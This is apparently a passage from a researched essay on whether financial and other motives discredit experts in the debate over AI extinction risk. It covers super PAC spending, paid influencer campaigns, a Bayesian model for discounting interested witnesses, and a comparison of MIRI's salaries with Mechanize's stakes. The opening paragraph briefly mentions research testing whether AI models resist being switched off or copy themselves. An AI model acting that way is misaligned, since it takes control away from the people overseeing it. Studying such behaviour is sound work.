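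Researchers have less to measure when they study the risk of extinction from AI. They have no known equivalent of an orbit to track, and no record of past cases in which machines more capable than people were built. They can test whether today's models resist being switched off or copy themselves, but the worried and sceptical forecasters who debated the risk in 2023 expected such results to resolve little of their disagreement.

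Some ways of checking claims about risk do not require the feared event, or anything like it, to happen. The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that a "red team" should try to prove a collider dangerous while a "blue team" assessed it as objectively as possible. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before the experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. AI companies and governments could adopt both proposals. A red team would still have to rely on arguments, whereas astronomers could use a telescope, but it might catch errors like the ones Kent found.

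These four cases cannot show how often experts accused of self-interest turn out to be biased or mistaken, because they were chosen for being famous and well documented. A list that included scientists who worked for tobacco companies would look worse for the accused. No investigation established that money had produced the experts' main conclusion in any of the four cases, but even in a random sample, zero out of four would be compatible with a true rate of about one in two.

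## The charge turned on the critics

Many people who tell the public not to worry about AI have an interest in finding no danger, as the particle physicists did. Risk advocates often answer the charge of bias by pointing this out. Their answer combines a factual claim, that critics have interests too, with an inference about how this affects the charge. The factual claim is easy to document for some critics and false for others, and both camps tend to get the inference wrong.

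### Money for lighter regulation

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began work in August 2025, is the biggest spender for lighter AI regulation. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* names its funders as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) adds that the group planned to spend up to $125 million on this year's elections. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, which strict rules could hurt. Andreessen made the bias charge in a 2023 essay, comparing AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, and he would gain if people believed it.

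*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, from federal election records, that Leading the Future and its rival Public First, whose donors include Amodei, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went into the race of Alex Bores, who had written a New York law that makes AI companies publish their safety protocols. Leading the Future's network opposed him, Public First's supported him, and he lost.

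This spending shows what the donors want from Congress, but not that they have paid anyone to call extinction risk a myth. According to the Los Angeles Times, Leading the Future's advertisements cover subjects such as the economy and immigration, and need not mention AI.

Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reports that Innovation Council Action, which supports Trump's AI policy, planned to spend more than $100 million. David Sacks endorsed the group. Hashim (2026, *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*) found in a Utah filing that two of its three directors are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft replied that it is not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that its employees may serve on boards in a personal capacity. Popular Information's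 *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the group had drafted web pages, no longer online, that called concerns about AI safety and job losses "hoaxes".

The $100 million is harder to trace than the directors. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that a June search of government records found no spending, although the group's spokesperson insisted that earlier reports about its spending were accurate. In November Hashim wrote that the money had never materialised. A risk advocate who cited the sum as proof that the backlash was paid for would have a weaker case than Sacks had when he alleged a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex", because his figure was at least believable.

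### Critics with a stake and critics without one

Some of the best-known sceptics would probably be poorer if governments came to treat advanced AI like weapons research. Jensen Huang made his fortune at Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Yann LeCun worked at Meta for more than a decade before he co-founded an AI company.

Other critics have no interest comparable to Andreessen's. Calo is a law professor, and Torres is equally fierce toward AI companies and their safety researchers. As a group, the superforecasters who gave a median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI had no professional stake in the technology, and they stood to win prizes for accuracy. Cremer and Kemp criticised the field while they worked at institutes that its donors supported, so they had a financial reason to keep quiet. Andreessen's interest is no reason to distrust any of them.

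Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out how much of the criticism comes from the industry. He used AI tools to search Twitter for keywords and collect more than 10,000 posts, along with dozens of accounts attacking risk advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributes much of the activity to the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, a16z and people connected with them. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

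He also names frequent posters with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams (the "Health Ranger") and, on the left, Jim Stewartson. He concedes that many groups that warn about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism.

Johnston runs the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, so he has a stake in the dispute. A bigger problem is that he looked for accounts that attacked risk advocates and did not report a matching search for accounts that defended them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the hostile accounts had industry ties. That would be striking if only 20% of all prominent accounts that discuss AI had them, but not if 55% did, because people talk about the business they work in. The timing is also ambiguous, because people with no connection to each other would also have posted that week after reading about the same resignation.

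Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which the Midas Project published in November, offers better evidence of payment. It identifies more than 80 influencers who had probably received money for linking to articles that mostly favoured the industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". The influencers' shortened links passed through the same tracking address, and many of the pages they led to carried a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers by the click or sign-up. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future. Obsolete cites an earlier report that marketing agencies had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message about the threat from China.

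The claim of covert coordination requires hidden payments that align what people say, and this evidence comes closer to showing them than anything critics have produced about risk advocates. ControlAI also pays online creators, so the difference would be that these payments were hidden. But the tracking links seldom reveal which client paid. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* notes that nothing conclusively ties Nvidia to the posts, and that OpenAI has distanced itself from Leading the Future. The most common themes, that Anthropic and OpenAI are too "woke" and that the administration is right about selling chips to China, also have little to do with whether AI could kill everyone.

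### Yampolskiy's and Baum's accounts of doubt

Risk advocates were explaining away their critics long before these campaigns. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists six kinds of sceptic. Five are mistaken for reasons unrelated to money. They may have no training in AI, be experts in the wrong branch of it, be sceptics by profession, not have read the literature, or know only a weak version of the argument. The sixth kind has a conflict of interest, because their careers, reputations and stock options depend on AI development continuing unobstructed. Yampolskiy compares these people to the tobacco representatives who assured the public that cigarettes were safe. He adds that most people tend to be optimistic about risks to themselves.

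He also has a small piece of direct evidence. Some senior researchers were worried about how an earlier paper on deliberately harmful AI might affect research funding, and they contacted its writers for that reason. This shows that they cared about funding, though they may still have judged the danger correctly.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, had considered in 2018 how somebody might use such doubts. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised scepticism, which serves some other purpose. He argued that companies wanting to avoid regulation could promote doubt about superintelligent AI, much as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the harm from smoking. They would find it easy because the subject is so uncertain and there are already many sceptics to quote. At the time, he thought most of the scepticism was honest.

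The influencer campaigns of 2026 partly bear out Baum's warning. But he says a company gets most of its material from people who mean what they say, so proof that it promoted a sceptic's article would not show that the sceptic wrote it for money. Baum also suggested that people may reject the idea of superintelligence without any company's encouragement, because it would hurt their self-worth to think that computers could soon surpass them.

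Yampolskiy's list often assumes what his opponents dispute. He defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, meaning the consensus among AI safety researchers. He says that other AI researchers are the wrong people to ask, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. But people who worry about AI are more likely to enter AI safety, so asking only safety researchers nearly guarantees a worried answer. Someone who thinks the consensus is mistaken has no reason to accept this diagnosis of her own doubts, so the diagnosis fails Christensen's independence condition. The passage about stock options meets the condition, because people on both sides can agree that unobstructed development makes the options more valuable.

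### Motives that can explain either opinion

The forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* illustrates similar motives with invented characters, though it acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the danger. Alan, a manager at a technology company, wants a promotion and a house. Ada, a young researcher, skips her slides about extinction because the speakers before her sounded so confident. A reader could easily invent characters with the opposite motives.

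| Motive | How it could favour reassurance | How it could favour alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Shares may lose value if governments restrict AI | A salary depends on donors who fear AI |
| Fear of looking foolish | Ada speaks after confident colleagues | Ada speaks after frightened colleagues |
| Self-worth | It hurts to think a machine could replace us | It is flattering to work on humanity's biggest problem |
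| Imagination | Nobody can describe the catastrophe in detail | Everyone has seen one at the cinema |
| Hope | Safe AI might cure a sick relative | Someone who has predicted disaster for years wants to be proved right |

In an online discussion of why experts fear extinction from AI more than superforecasters do, one person rejected self-interest as an explanation because it was just as easy to say that AI developers profit from playing down the danger. The person also argued that the explanation would read the same with nuclear war or climate change in place of AI.

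The objection is valid but limited. It applies to an executive's shares, which could explain a reassurance as easily as a warning. But motives may still influence what people say. Anyone who cites a motive has to state beforehand which way it should bias a person's claims, as medical researchers can when a company pays for a trial of its own drug.

Amodei and Zuckerberg both own large stakes in companies that build AI, yet Amodei warns about AI and Zuckerberg reassures, so a financial stake alone doesn't predict which side someone will take. A more specific theory is that strict rules help the few laboratories that already lead and hurt chip makers and investors in start-ups. This fits Anthropic, Nvidia and a16z fairly well. It doesn't easily explain OpenAI, whose chief executive endorsed pacing while its president was funding a super PAC that opposes strict AI laws. A critic could reply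 that OpenAI is backing both sides to be safe, but then the theory could explain whatever OpenAI's leaders do.

Some risk advocates say they are tempted to overrate any argument that AI is safe to build, because they love technology and expect safe AI to spare their families from disease and early death. If so, their alarm is harder to explain as wishful thinking. But they are relying on introspection, which is a poor test of bias, and they may also enjoy being right.

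### Two witnesses with a stake

Even if both camps are biased, a critic's stake in the debate does not make a risk advocate with her own stake more reliable.

The earlier worked example shows what a reader should do instead. She starts with a 10% estimate that the risk is large, and a warning from the interested expert has a likelihood ratio of 1.27. An interested critic with the opposite habits reassures her with probability 0.95 if the risk is small and 0.75 if it is large, so his reassurance has a ratio of 0.79. A disinterested critic's would have a ratio of 0.25, the reciprocal of the disinterested expert's 4. If she hears one warning and one reassurance from people who judged independently, she multiplies the two ratios.

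| Who has a stake | Ratio for the warning | Ratio for the reassurance | Combined ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 10% |
| Both | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 10% |
| Only the critic | 4 | 0.79 | 3.2 | 26% |
| Only the risk advocate | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 3% |

If she discounts the critic and the risk advocate equally, she is left with her prior and the arguments she has checked herself. Her estimate is about eight times higher if she thinks only the critic is biased than if she thinks only the advocate is. So each camp gains by drawing attention to the other's interests and not its own. This would happen even if everyone involved were sincere.

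Discounting every expert equally can still change her conclusion. If three experts warned her and one reassured her, she should reach 64% if all four were disinterested, but only 15% if all four had a stake. The charge that everyone is biased therefore weakens a case based on a long list of signatures more than one based on an argument.

### MIRI's salaries and Mechanize's business

To discount one side more than the other, a reader needs a reason, independent of who is right about AI, to think that its motive is stronger or more clearly favours one conclusion. Early in 2026 a group of effective altruists tried to compare the two sides' motives in an online argument. Founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works to speed up AI, had criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on stories and untestable claims. One reader suspected motivated reasoning because the founders stood to make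 a fortune from AI.

Another reader answered that the same logic applied to Yudkowsky and Soares. According to this reader, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that extinction was very unlikely. The reader added that their experience would help them little elsewhere, whereas Mechanize's founders could use their skills to make AI safer.

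The best reply was that a salary gives someone a financial motive only if they would earn less after changing their mind:

financial motive = what they earn with the belief − what they could earn without it

The person who made this reply said that OpenAI paid starting salaries of $310,000 to $460,000 for research on severe risks, probably with another $500,000 in shares, and that METR paid up to $450,000. If Soares, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, could get even the lowest of those OpenAI salaries, he gives up at least $75,000 a year by working for MIRI. Yudkowsky gains $200,000 a year from his present job if he could get $400,000 elsewhere, but loses $400,000 a year if he could get a million.

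People disagreed widely about how much Yudkowsky and Soares could earn and what their endorsement would be worth. One person thought that each could earn more than $1 million a year and that their endorsement would be worth billions to an AI company. Another doubted that Yudkowsky had the technical skills for a junior research post. A third was willing to bet $10,000 that Anthropic would not pay $3 billion for an endorsement. These estimates seemed to depend heavily on how good people thought Yudkowsky's ideas were. That question is close to the original dispute, so this part of the comparison fails the independence condition, although Soares's earlier jobs are a matter of record.

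Mechanize's founders could gain far more than Yudkowsky. A 1% chance of making $1 billion would be worth $10 million on average, nearly seventeen years of the salary attributed to him. One founder acknowledged that he stood to profit much more from his views than Yudkowsky did. But he said he had expressed those views publicly since at least 2023, before he had any intention of starting an AI company, and that he could have kept quiet or founded a company with a safety-minded image. Somebody replied that this was a good answer to a charge of lying but a weaker one to a charge of motivated reasoning, since people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves. The reader who had brought up MIRI's salaries agreed that Yudkowsky's early statements were likewise evidence that money did not drive his views.

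Yudkowsky mentioned what Ballantyne would call an enlightening factor. He said he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. He also said he had changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main donor, who had been paying for rapid progress in AI, that making AI's aims safe might also take work. In the early 2020s he declared that this work would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned mainly to warning the world.

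Both changes were towards greater alarm, so his keeping his job doesn't show that donors would have kept paying him if he had said the danger had passed. The gift is better evidence, because he could keep it whatever he said.

On money alone, Mechanize's founders seem to have the stronger motive, because a start-up's possible profits are much larger than the difference between two salaries. People can accept that reason whatever they believe about extinction. It is less clear how far the money distorts anyone's judgement. The founder who replied thought that friends and colleagues influence people's opinions far more than money does. If he is right, Yudkowsky could have the stronger motive, since he has spent more than twenty years among people who admire him partly for this belief.

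The reader who had brought up the salaries, and had first recommended the essay, complained that only one comment addressed its substance. Nearly everyone had discussed what the book's writers and their critics were paid, though anyone could have opened the book and checked whether its claims were testable.

### Disclosure on both sides

To compare motives fairly, readers need to know who funds each side. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants. Innovation Council Action and Build American AI are nonprofits that can keep their donors secret, but so is Public First Action, which Anthropic supports. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, which the other two nonprofits had not yet done. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, so self-interest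 doesn't easily explain its criticism of a group on the same side.

Uneven disclosure can make the more open side look more corrupt. Suppose each side has 50 organisations with an awkward donor. If one side publishes all its donors and the other publishes only a fifth, a reporter will find 50 awkward ties on the first side and 10 on the second. Readers may conclude that the open side is five times as compromised, and its members will learn to publish less.

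Openness also gives opponents something to quote. In *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, someone Transformer had asked for comment said that Open Philanthropy and other groups on an "ideological crusade" funded Transformer's staff. Transformer printed the statement and linked to a list of its donors. Readers are better off knowing about the donors, but rebutting the article would still have required explaining the nonprofit's payments.

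Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political gifts ahead of the midterms from AI companies and investors, including both Anthropic and Brockman, and calls for stronger disclosure by all such donors. Colin McGlynn, who works on AI policy at Demand Progress Action, told The New Republic that he would rather none of these super PACs existed, but that while they do, he prefers to have some of the money on the side of regulation. That preference is reasonable for someone who wants regulation, but it would be a bad reason to let that side hide its donors, because opponents of regulation could claim the same exemption.
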